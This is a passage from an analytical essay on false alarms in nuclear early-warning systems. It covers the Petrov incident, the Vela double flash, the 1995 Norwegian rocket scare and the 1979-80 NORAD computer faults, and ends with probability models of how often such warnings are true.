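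Gavrilin wanted engineers to collect data on many crossings of the day-night line and use it to "teach" the software to allow for them. The problem he described would now be called distribution shift, because the software was operating in conditions its designers hadn't prepared it for. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently also began keeping a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so it would not pick up the same glint. Forden and colleagues treat the addition of this satellite as support for their explanation. They add that engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

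### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

The 1983 alarm came when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, show that in 1981 the KGB made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike its main objective. They also show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its autumn 1983 exercises as cover for a first strike. An officer who confirmed the alarm would have told them what they already half expected. Forden and colleagues (2000) considered the incident "all but disastrous", though they said it was unclear who could have authorised a launch.

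Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Petrov ran the satellite part of the warning system, and there were three levels of command above his: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff would have set up a conference call with the political leadership. Podvig thinks the leaders would then, at most, have issued a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command opened the channels for sending one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

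The Soviet Union had practical reasons for waiting. It had no radars close to the United States, so even with satellites its leaders would have had very little time to launch on warning. It also expected to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of the mobile missile launchers would survive, but they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

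Another incident supports Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran a training program without telling his superiors. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the launch procedure.

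The argument's weak point is that it describes what the procedure required. Podvig acknowledges that the system technically allowed a launch on warning data alone, so leaders who expected to be killed within minutes could have departed from the plan. He relies mostly on memoirs and interviews because the documents remain closed. His Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) also points out that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept quiet, and that Petrov didn't know either. The evidence supports a smaller claim than the popular one: Petrov gave his superiors a correct judgement early, while the computer was sending them a false alarm, but a launch would still have required several further decisions.

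Some of that protection may have weakened since. The clause on missile launches in Russia's nuclear doctrine dates from 2020. Podvig says a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. He also thinks it helped that Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable. An officer with a better system has less reason to doubt it, which is one source of automation bias.

### The double flash of September 1979

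The American Vela satellites watched for nuclear explosions rather than missile launches. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes. The fireball first shines for about a thousandth of a second, until the shock wave heats the surrounding air so much that it becomes opaque and hides the light. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air clears and the fireball shines again for much longer. Very few other things produce this pattern.

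At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, two optical sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. It looked like an explosion of two to three kilotons in the far south of the Indian Ocean, according to Intel Today's *5 Years Ago — Declassified Files Shed Light on the VELA Incident* (2021). The sensors could only place the flash within an area about 3,000 miles across, which included parts of the South Atlantic and the tip of Africa.

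Fairewinds' *Flash from the past* recounts that analysts at the American nuclear laboratories told their superiors the signal had all the marks of a nuclear test. The Air Force issued an alert overnight, and President Jimmy Carter called a meeting in the White House Situation Room the next day. The analysts had good reason to be confident, because Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes and other evidence had confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion.

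According to doc.surf's *Vela incident*, an October assessment for the National Security Council reported that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that a small nuclear explosion had occurred, though this time nobody had found radioactive debris or matching seismic or underwater sound signals. The Council later changed its assessment to "inconclusive". The satellite was past its planned lifetime, and its sensor for detecting an explosion's electromagnetic pulse no longer worked.

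The flash was over empty ocean and harmed no one, so nobody had to decide within minutes how to respond. The government had time to study the signal and set up more than one group to do so. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists concluded in October 1979 that the flash was likely a nuclear test, according to History News Network's *South Atlantic Mystery Flash in September 1979 Raised Questions about Nuclear Test*. The panel's findings became public only when Burr and Cohen (2016) published them in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*.

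A White House panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the opposite conclusion in mid-1980. Today I Found Out's *The Vela Incident* quotes its finding that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion". The panel noticed that the two sensors disagreed about the strength of the second flash. Their readings of a distant explosion should stay in the same proportion throughout, whereas something close to the satellite might look different to each. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

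Studies released by the National Security Archive (2006) show that many officials and scientists rejected this conclusion. Critics have also pointed out that it suited the Carter administration. The main suspect was Israel, perhaps with South African help, and a confirmed test would have forced the president to act against a partner in his Middle East peace agreement. The conclusion could still have been correct, however, and the mismatch between the sensors was hard to explain if there had been a test.

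Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, re-examined the optical signal using newer research on interplanetary dust and high-speed impacts. According to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, they found that the Ruina panel never offered a model of how a meteoroid would produce such a signal, and that the double flash was consistent with a nuclear explosion. This weakens the meteoroid explanation but does not prove there was an explosion.

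In a 2018 companion paper, the same two researchers presented other kinds of evidence. Laboratory tests had found iodine-131 in the thyroid glands of some Australian sheep slaughtered in the following weeks. Nuclear explosions produce this isotope, and half of it decays every eight days, so it must have been released recently. The researchers argued that the sheep could have grazed under the path of the fallout. They also cited declassified letters and reports describing underwater sounds, which the US Naval Research Laboratory had analysed in 1980 and linked to an explosion. The laboratory's own report is still classified, so outsiders can't check the analysis, and the sheep provide only indirect evidence. But the sounds, the iodine and the flash are all consistent with roughly the same time and region, and a meteoroid would explain only the flash.

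The balance of public evidence now favours the view that the flash was a nuclear test. If it was, the first analysts read the satellite's data correctly, and the expert panel that overruled them was wrong. American agencies never agreed on a cause, and Cohen and Burr describe a 2019 conference at which former officials revisited the question. No public document shows that the United States changed its sensors because of the incident. It later put nuclear-detonation sensors on its GPS satellites, which let several satellites observe the same explosion, but the first of these flew in 1980, too soon for the flash to have prompted the design.

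The incident is also relevant to the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating. A government that waits needs to be sure it can recognise one. A single flash over a remote ocean is much harder to identify than an attack on cities and silos, but the experts had months to study this one and still disagreed.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any they had launched there before. It flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres.

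The Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, raised this alarm when the rocket climbed into its view. The radar correctly detected a large rocket with several stages. The rocket's height and range resembled those of a Trident II, the missile on American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). An officer could fear that a single missile was a first shot, meant to blind the radars before a larger attack, although it might also seem an unlikely way to start a war, as Petrov had reasoned in 1983.

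Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch about a month earlier, and mariners had received warnings of where the stages would fall. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and it may not have reached the early-warning command centre either. The operators knew the site only for smaller rockets, so the size of this one may have added to the confusion.

Accounts differ on what happened next. The radar's report seems to have set off an alarm and reached some command centre in Moscow. Later that day the Russian news agency Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that Russia had shot the missile down. Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, to talk to his military leaders during the incident.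 EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, repeats this in its history and adds that Russia put its nuclear forces on alert.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the device to him the day after the launch. That evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from a private communication from Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command. Yeltsin was under heavy criticism at the time for the war in Chechnya and may have wanted to appear in command, though he was also the one person certain to know whether he had used the briefcase.

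The popular story has other problems. McKevitt (2026) writes in *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* that Russia took the rocket for a missile heading straight for Moscow, and that the danger lasted just over an hour. The rocket flew north, away from Moscow, and its flight lasted only about 20 minutes. The longer figure may reflect how long it took to withdraw the false news report.

It isn't publicly known who cancelled the alarm or exactly when. The radar itself probably resolved it by showing that the rocket would land far from Russia.

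### What satellites could have added

Russia's early-warning satellites could have helped little in 1995. They had been built mainly to watch the American missile fields, and Forden and colleagues contrast their limited coverage with the global coverage of the American satellites. At best, they could have shown that no missiles were leaving silos in the United States. That would have somewhat reassured anyone worried about a larger attack, but it would not have identified the rocket.

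A satellite with a clear view of Norway could have shown that the plume rose from a known research site on land, rather than from the sea as a submarine's missile would have. But its infrared sensors would also have confirmed the launch that radar had correctly detected. Dual phenomenology therefore offers little protection when the rocket is real, and officers need other information, such as a notice from the country that launched it, to identify it.

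It is uncertain whether Russia's satellites could do better now. Andrei Revenok, who commanded Russia's main missile-warning centre in 2019, writes in the volume by Поздеев that the new Tundra satellites monitor launch areas throughout the northern hemisphere, which the older ones did not. The American physicist Postol (2022) concludes from the Tundra satellites' orbits that they still look at the edge of the Earth's disk and so lack general coverage. Checking either claim would require more information about the sensors.

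### How dangerous was it?

Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, and formal agreements on launch notices address the same weakness. How close Russia came to a launch is still disputed. *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*, in Smithsonian magazine, states in its headline that the world narrowly avoided nuclear war. The main argument for taking the danger seriously is the short warning time. Postol estimates that Russian radars would give the leadership only seven or eight minutes' warning of a Trident attack, which would leave very little time to correct a mistaken identification.

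But relations between Russia and the United States were much better than in 1983, and the radar was tracking only one rocket. Yeltsin's briefcase was a terminal for consulting his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If he did use it, the leaders were discussing the alarm, as the procedure required. They could then have issued the preliminary command, but no account of the incident suggests that they did.

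## What happened when the computers behind the sensors failed?

In the false alarms of 1983 and 1995, the sensors had responded to something outside the warning system. In three American alerts, on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, the satellites and radars detected no attack. The false missile reports came from NORAD's computers, which sent them to other command posts in the same form as genuine ones. The most detailed public account of the 1980 alerts is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated them for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

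### Two routes to the command posts

NORAD's command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where a computer system called 427M processed the warning data. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical part of the system because it controlled all incoming and outgoing messages.

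NORAD sent its results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which look for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to these three posts as well as to NORAD, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore compare the direct data from the satellites and radars with the results from NORAD's computers. In each of the three alerts, the missiles appeared only in the data from NORAD.

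### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, written to test the 427M system, appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The system automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the memo through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

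According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and operators couldn't tell at first that the attack was false. Their difficulty is understandable because a test scenario is supposed to look real. The physicist David Wright (2015) describes the scenario in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* as a recognisable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

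The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the second of the three stages of consultation. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the display. The DSP satellites and the radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so the consultation stopped before reaching the president.

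By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had left Andrews Air Force Base without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces.

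Brown's timing may be too favourable. The National Security Archive later headed a release of documents with a more alarming version, in which NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown's count covered only submarine-launched missiles, so the larger number is compatible with it, but NORAD's reported conclusion contradicts his account. Brown was writing partly to reassure the president, but he describes specifically how officers at SAC and the Pentagon used the direct data to rule out an attack. It is less certain what NORAD itself concluded, and when.

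Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software had moved into the live display. NORAD investigated for four months but still couldn't reproduce the failure in a final test in February 1980. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that human error, computer error or both could have caused it.

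Brown had already assured Carter in November that the incident could not happen again, because NORAD had forbidden staff to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it first. That assurance was too strong, since nobody knew exactly how the data had got through. NORAD had also foreseen the danger, and its officers told Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money.

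On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that senior American leaders had not been told about it at the time. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was needlessly insulting. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

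### The false missile counts of June 1980

The alerts of June 1980 began in a routine test of NORAD's communications. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that its lines to them were open. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages, began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors appeared in random spaces and reached random command posts.

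The first sign came on 28 May, when a smaller version of the later incident occurred, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper by Captain Victor Budura of NORAD's operations staff. Displays at SAC and the alternate centre showed different numbers of missiles, while those at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, 200 according to the Archive. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines, because in a real attack the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

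The false data soon returned. SAC's display now showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference, in which the command posts tried to find the source of the data. By then they all believed the data were wrong. The duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

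A threat assessment conference automatically triggered other precautions. As an unintended result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. The plane stopped there because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's displays. The *New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had been informed, but neither detail appears in the government's fact sheets.

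NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which reappeared at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the alternate centre's showed 2,020 missiles, and the Pentagon's showed six. SAC again sent crews to start their engines. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says that this time the officers resolved the alert without a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command post did not move. NORAD switched to a backup computer.

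Hart and Goldwater present the faulty chip as the established cause. Engineers from several companies and laboratories examined it, ruled out tarnish on its pins and concluded that it was at fault. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again. Intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce, and the pattern of twos fits a faulty chip well. The chip was therefore probably a cause, and the choice of message format certainly was, because it allowed such a small fault to produce an apparent attack.

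### How officers recognised the false attacks

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the 3 June data. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Only the first would have helped much in November 1979, when the simulated attack followed a realistic pattern and appeared on several command posts' screens at once. The screens agreed because they all displayed the same false data from NORAD. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent checks.

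Displays can also disagree when no computer has failed. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Two command posts could therefore disagree about the size of a real attack, and an officer who took the disagreement as proof of a computer fault might dismiss a true warning.

Checking the displays against direct sensor data worked in all three alerts because the faults lay between the sensors and the displays. It would not have helped if the satellites had reported sunlight as missiles, as the Soviet satellite did in 1983. It also depended on working satellites and radars. If a satellite link had failed at the same moment, the lack of launches in its data would have been very weak evidence that there was no attack.

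Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at each step. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. These judgements are about different dangers. Bombers with their engines running could not have attacked without further orders, but Soviet officers might have noticed the preparations and taken their own precautions. When reporters asked whether this could start a chain reaction, an American defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

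The two senators were more worried about a real attack beginning during a false alarm. They found an "air of confusion" on 3 June even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong, because the staff were busy looking for the source of the error. They doubted that any checklist could cover every situation, and asked whether controllers could have dealt with real missiles if they had followed the false ones.

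### Did Brzezinski receive a call at three in the morning?

The best-known story about these alerts appears in a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles, then called again to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to the night of 9 November 1979.

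That date is probably wrong. The November alarm took place in mid-morning, Washington time. Brown's memo mentions no call to Brzezinski. The alarm also lasted less than six minutes, which would have left little time for three calls with pauses between them.

The story fits 3 June 1980 better. That alert began at 2:26 a.m., SAC was preparing its bombers, and a circuit that changed zeros to twos could produce the figure 2,200. Odom also listened to the conference that night, and the headline of the Archive's later release quotes him calling it "eerie". The figure of 250 and the exercise tapes don't fit that date, so the story may combine two incidents.

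Odom's memos also raise the possibility that Brzezinski learned of such alerts only afterwards. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon connected Odom to a conference about a missile that a West Coast radar had apparently detected. He listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officers considered a call that would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Later that day, Odom (1979) described all this to Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. He wrote that he could have connected Brzezinski and the president at once, but they would have had only uncertain data.

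The same thing happened in March 1980, after missiles that Soviet submarines fired in training appeared to threaten part of North America. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended five minutes later. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so there may well have been a night call. But these documents do not confirm it or support the claim that the November alarm came within a minute of reaching Carter.

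### What NORAD repaired

After the November alarm, NORAD built a $16 million test facility outside Cheyenne Mountain. It had equipment equivalent to the 427M system, so programmers could test software there without using the live warning computers. The facility began limited work in September 1980, after the June alerts, which it would not have prevented.

The June repairs dealt with the messages that NORAD's computers sent to the other command posts. Before the alerts, NORAD's staff could not see these messages. NORAD installed a display of them and an alarm that sounded whenever the system sent an active missile warning. New software traced each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. NORAD also replaced the filler messages with ordinary communications tests that had no space for missile counts.

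Another addition was a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way to detect errors in transmitted data. The sender's computer calculates a short check value from the whole message and attaches it. The receiver's computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the values differ. If the check value is 16 bits long, a randomly garbled message has about a one in 65,000 chance of passing. But the check can't detect errors that occur before the sender's computer calculates the value. If a circuit has already turned 000 into 200, the computer will attach a check value that matches the false message, and the receiver will accept it.

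The table compares the main repairs with the two kinds of failure. The assessments follow from how each repair works.

| Repair | Test data in the live system (November 1979) | Altered missile counts (June 1980) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test facility | Removes the source | No effect |
| Check that output matches input | No effect, because the input is already false | Detects the change |
| Cyclic redundancy check | No effect | Detects changes made after the check value is calculated |
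| New format for line tests | No effect | Leaves no missile count to alter |
| Comparison with direct sensor data | Exposes the false attack | Exposes the false attack |

Only the last repair deals with both failures, and it relies on officers as well as equipment. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. After June, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands not to raise readiness or move forces on computer-generated data alone. The comparison takes some of the time bombers need to escape, but on 3 June it would have kept the crews out of their aircraft.

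In the meantime the command posts kept a secure telephone line, known as Voice Tell, open between them so that an officer could immediately contradict a false display. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. NORAD's staff told Hart and Goldwater that equipment might send false information two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. GAO supported Brown's warning in 1985, when it testified that NORAD had addressed the known problems but "the false events have not stopped".

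### The warnings that did not reach Ukraine

NORAD had sent its filler messages to guard against the opposite failure, a warning that doesn't arrive. Ukraine, which depends on the United States for advance warning of Russian ballistic missiles, reported several such failures in October 2026. The Ukrainian news site Babel reports that no American warning came before at least two strikes on Kyiv in the middle of the month. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 18 October that the United States had resumed sharing intelligence. On the night of 19 October, Russia fired more ballistic missiles at Kyiv, killing one person and injuring at least eight, and Ukraine said it had again received no advance warning.

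The two governments disagree about the reason. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a software problem had affected Ukraine's early-warning system a few nights earlier and that US European Command was working on it. He didn't say the problem explained the strike of 19 October, and told reporters he did not know what had happened that night. Zelensky said Ukraine had been without American data on ballistic missile attacks for three days. Rubio denied this, saying "There was no pause", according to Fakti.bg. Babel mentions earlier reports that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence because of Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries.

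Fakti.bg, citing *Ukrainska Pravda*, reports that the Ukrainian air force received data before the second wave of missiles but not before the first. This makes a complete cut-off for the whole night less likely, but it fits an intermittent software fault, a late report or a decision to restore access partway through. An air force spokesman said that Ukraine and its partners were still looking for the reason and that it was not the first such case. Washington had not said publicly whether the software problem had been fixed or had affected the attack. Neither news report suggests that artificial intelligence was involved.

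A Ukrainian officer would find these explanations hard to tell apart, because in each case the display shows no missiles. Regular test messages can reveal a broken line, but not a fault further back. For example, they would still arrive if software discarded a launch report before it reached the transmitter. SAC's officers could check NORAD's reports against data directly from the satellites, but an ally that receives only finished warnings cannot do this, and its own radars can detect the missiles only later in their flight.

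## How likely is it that an attack warning is true?

The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 had a few minutes to judge whether missiles were really on their way. They needed to consider both how reliable their equipment was and the base rate, which is how often attacks happen, whatever the sensors are reporting.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two. In words, the probability that a warning is true equals the chance of a true warning divided by the chance of any warning, true or false. If A stands for an attack and W for a warning, the rule is:

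P(A | W) = P(W | A) P(A) / [P(W | A) P(A) + P(W | no A) P(no A)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the prior probability, the chance of an attack before the warning arrives. P(W | A) and P(W | no A) are the detection and false-alarm probabilities, here for an attack rather than a single launch. The officer wants to know P(A | W), the probability of an attack given the warning.

Using yearly rates is simpler and gives nearly the same answer. The share of warnings that are true is da / (da + f), where *a* is the expected number of attacks per year, *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the number of serious false warnings per year.

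### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes once a century, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and one serious false warning occurs each year. Over 10,000 years there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and 10,000 false warnings. Only 99 of the 10,099 warnings, or about 1 percent, would be true. Detecting all 100 attacks would hardly change this, because false warnings would still outnumber true ones by a hundred to one.

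Now suppose that a crisis raises the expected rate of attack to one a year, which means about an 8 percent chance of an attack in any one month. The same warning from the same equipment would then be true about half the time.

Machine learning might reduce the number of false warnings. The table shows what would happen if it removed 80 percent of them and detected real attacks just as reliably as before.

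| Expected attacks | One false warning a year | One false warning every five years |
|---|---|---|
| One a century | 1% true | 5% true |
| One a year (crisis) | 50% true | 83% true |

The improved system gives fewer false alarms, but those that remain are more believable. This is an improvement if officers and leaders respond to each warning as they did before, but people who know that a system has improved have good reason to trust it more. Imagine a leader who would launch only if at least 75 percent sure of an attack. In a crisis, a warning from the old system has a 50 percent chance of being true, so the leader waits. The new system raises that chance to 83 percent, so the leader launches, even though about one in six such warnings is false. The better system is therefore more dangerous in this example. The 75 percent threshold is as arbitrary as the other numbers, and a leader who would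 never launch before warheads land would not face this problem.

### Where the prior comes from

A computer's confidence rating, such as the one it gave the 1983 alarm, reflects only the software's own tests. It is not the probability of an attack, because it leaves out the base rate unless somebody supplies one. Borning (1987) recounts in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that on 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising Moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should respond.

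During the Cold War, NORAD based its prior estimate of the likelihood of attack on intelligence about Soviet intentions. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment of attack. In a crisis, therefore, alarming intelligence and a false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

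The rule moved confidence in the right direction, since a warning is more likely to be true in a crisis. But it gave a general judgement about Soviet intentions the same weight as a radar track of a missile, which is much more specific evidence. The people who supply such judgements may also be too sure of them. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assesses overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials.

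### What NORAD counted

The best public data on the false-warning rate are more than 40 years old. They come from *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, which used figures that NORAD supplied.

| Year | Routine missile displays | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
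| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

About one routine display in 18 led to an evaluation conference, and about one evaluation conference in 170 led to a threat assessment conference. The missile attack conference, which would bring in the president, never met.

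Most of these events were not false alarms. NORAD logged every launch it detected, including Soviet tests that intelligence had predicted. The widely repeated figure of more than 20,000 false warnings from American systems between 1977 and 1984 appears to include all the routine displays. The number of evaluation conferences is harder to interpret. It rose every year, but Marsh gives three reasons other than worsening equipment: operators were testing and calibrating more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

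Marsh called all six threat assessment conferences false alarms and wrote that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of them. White House records cast doubt on this, because they show that the March 1980 conference concerned missiles that Soviet submarines had fired. That conference and the one on 3 June would account for both of the table's entries for 1980. So even the smallest column in the table probably includes both computer faults and real launches that officers had to identify.

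The zeros after 1980 do not prove that the faults stopped, either. Marsh notes that NORAD's commander had become likely to halt the process if a sensor site did not confirm the computer's data. A fault that would have led to a threat assessment conference in 1980 might have ended at a lower level in 1982.

### Two false alarms at once

Marsh estimated how long the United States could expect to go without an accidental nuclear war under two policies. Under the first, a president might launch on a warning from one kind of sensor. She assumed one false alarm a year, based on six in six years, so the expected time before a war was at least one year. It could be longer because a false alarm would also have to last long enough and look real enough to persuade the president to launch.

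The second policy requires dual phenomenology, so an accidental launch needs false alarms from infrared and radar at the same time. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The two alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes of an ICBM's 30-minute flight to leave time for a launch, so the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With one alarm a year, the chance of this is about 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or one in 19,467, so the expected wait is 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, she used nine minutes and got 58,400 years.

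Marsh thought the real wait would be longer, because her calculation let two sensors of the same kind count as a match. But her estimate depends on the false alarms being independent. If one in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the wait would drop from 19,467 years to about 100. She had no data on how often false alarms share a cause, so her calculation is better evidence that a second independent sensor helps than that the actual system is safe.

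### One false alarm that lasts too long

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They argued that missiles with short flight times would leave a government almost no time to decide unless it adopted this policy, and that both superpowers probably believed a serious crisis would force them to adopt it.

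In this kind of model, the danger is an alarm that officers have not resolved by the time leaders must decide. Barrett and colleagues later used the same idea and calculated the chance that an alarm lasts longer than the decision time as e^(−w/y), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time officers take to resolve an alarm. They estimated *y* at between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5, based on the earlier work.

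A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the result is. At the 1983 rate of 255 evaluation conferences a year, a 30-day crisis would include about 21. If they take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the chances are as follows.

| Decision time | Chance that one alarm outlasts it | Chance that at least one does in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24% | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 3% | 49% |
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 7% |

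The 50 percent estimate is therefore believable for some decision times and far off for others. It also depends on which events count as alarms. Marsh had criticised an earlier version of the model, by Sennott and Crissey, for counting every evaluation conference as a false alarm, when many concerned real launches that threatened nobody. Wallace also used this broad definition when he told Peace Magazine that the United States had hundreds of false alarms a year and, on average, one extremely serious one. If only one conference in ten could be mistaken for an attack, the table's 49 percent figure would fall to about 7 percent.

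Even on the broad definition, the estimate is not the probability of war, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur, and because a leader facing an unresolved alarm could still decide to wait.

### A model of inadvertent war

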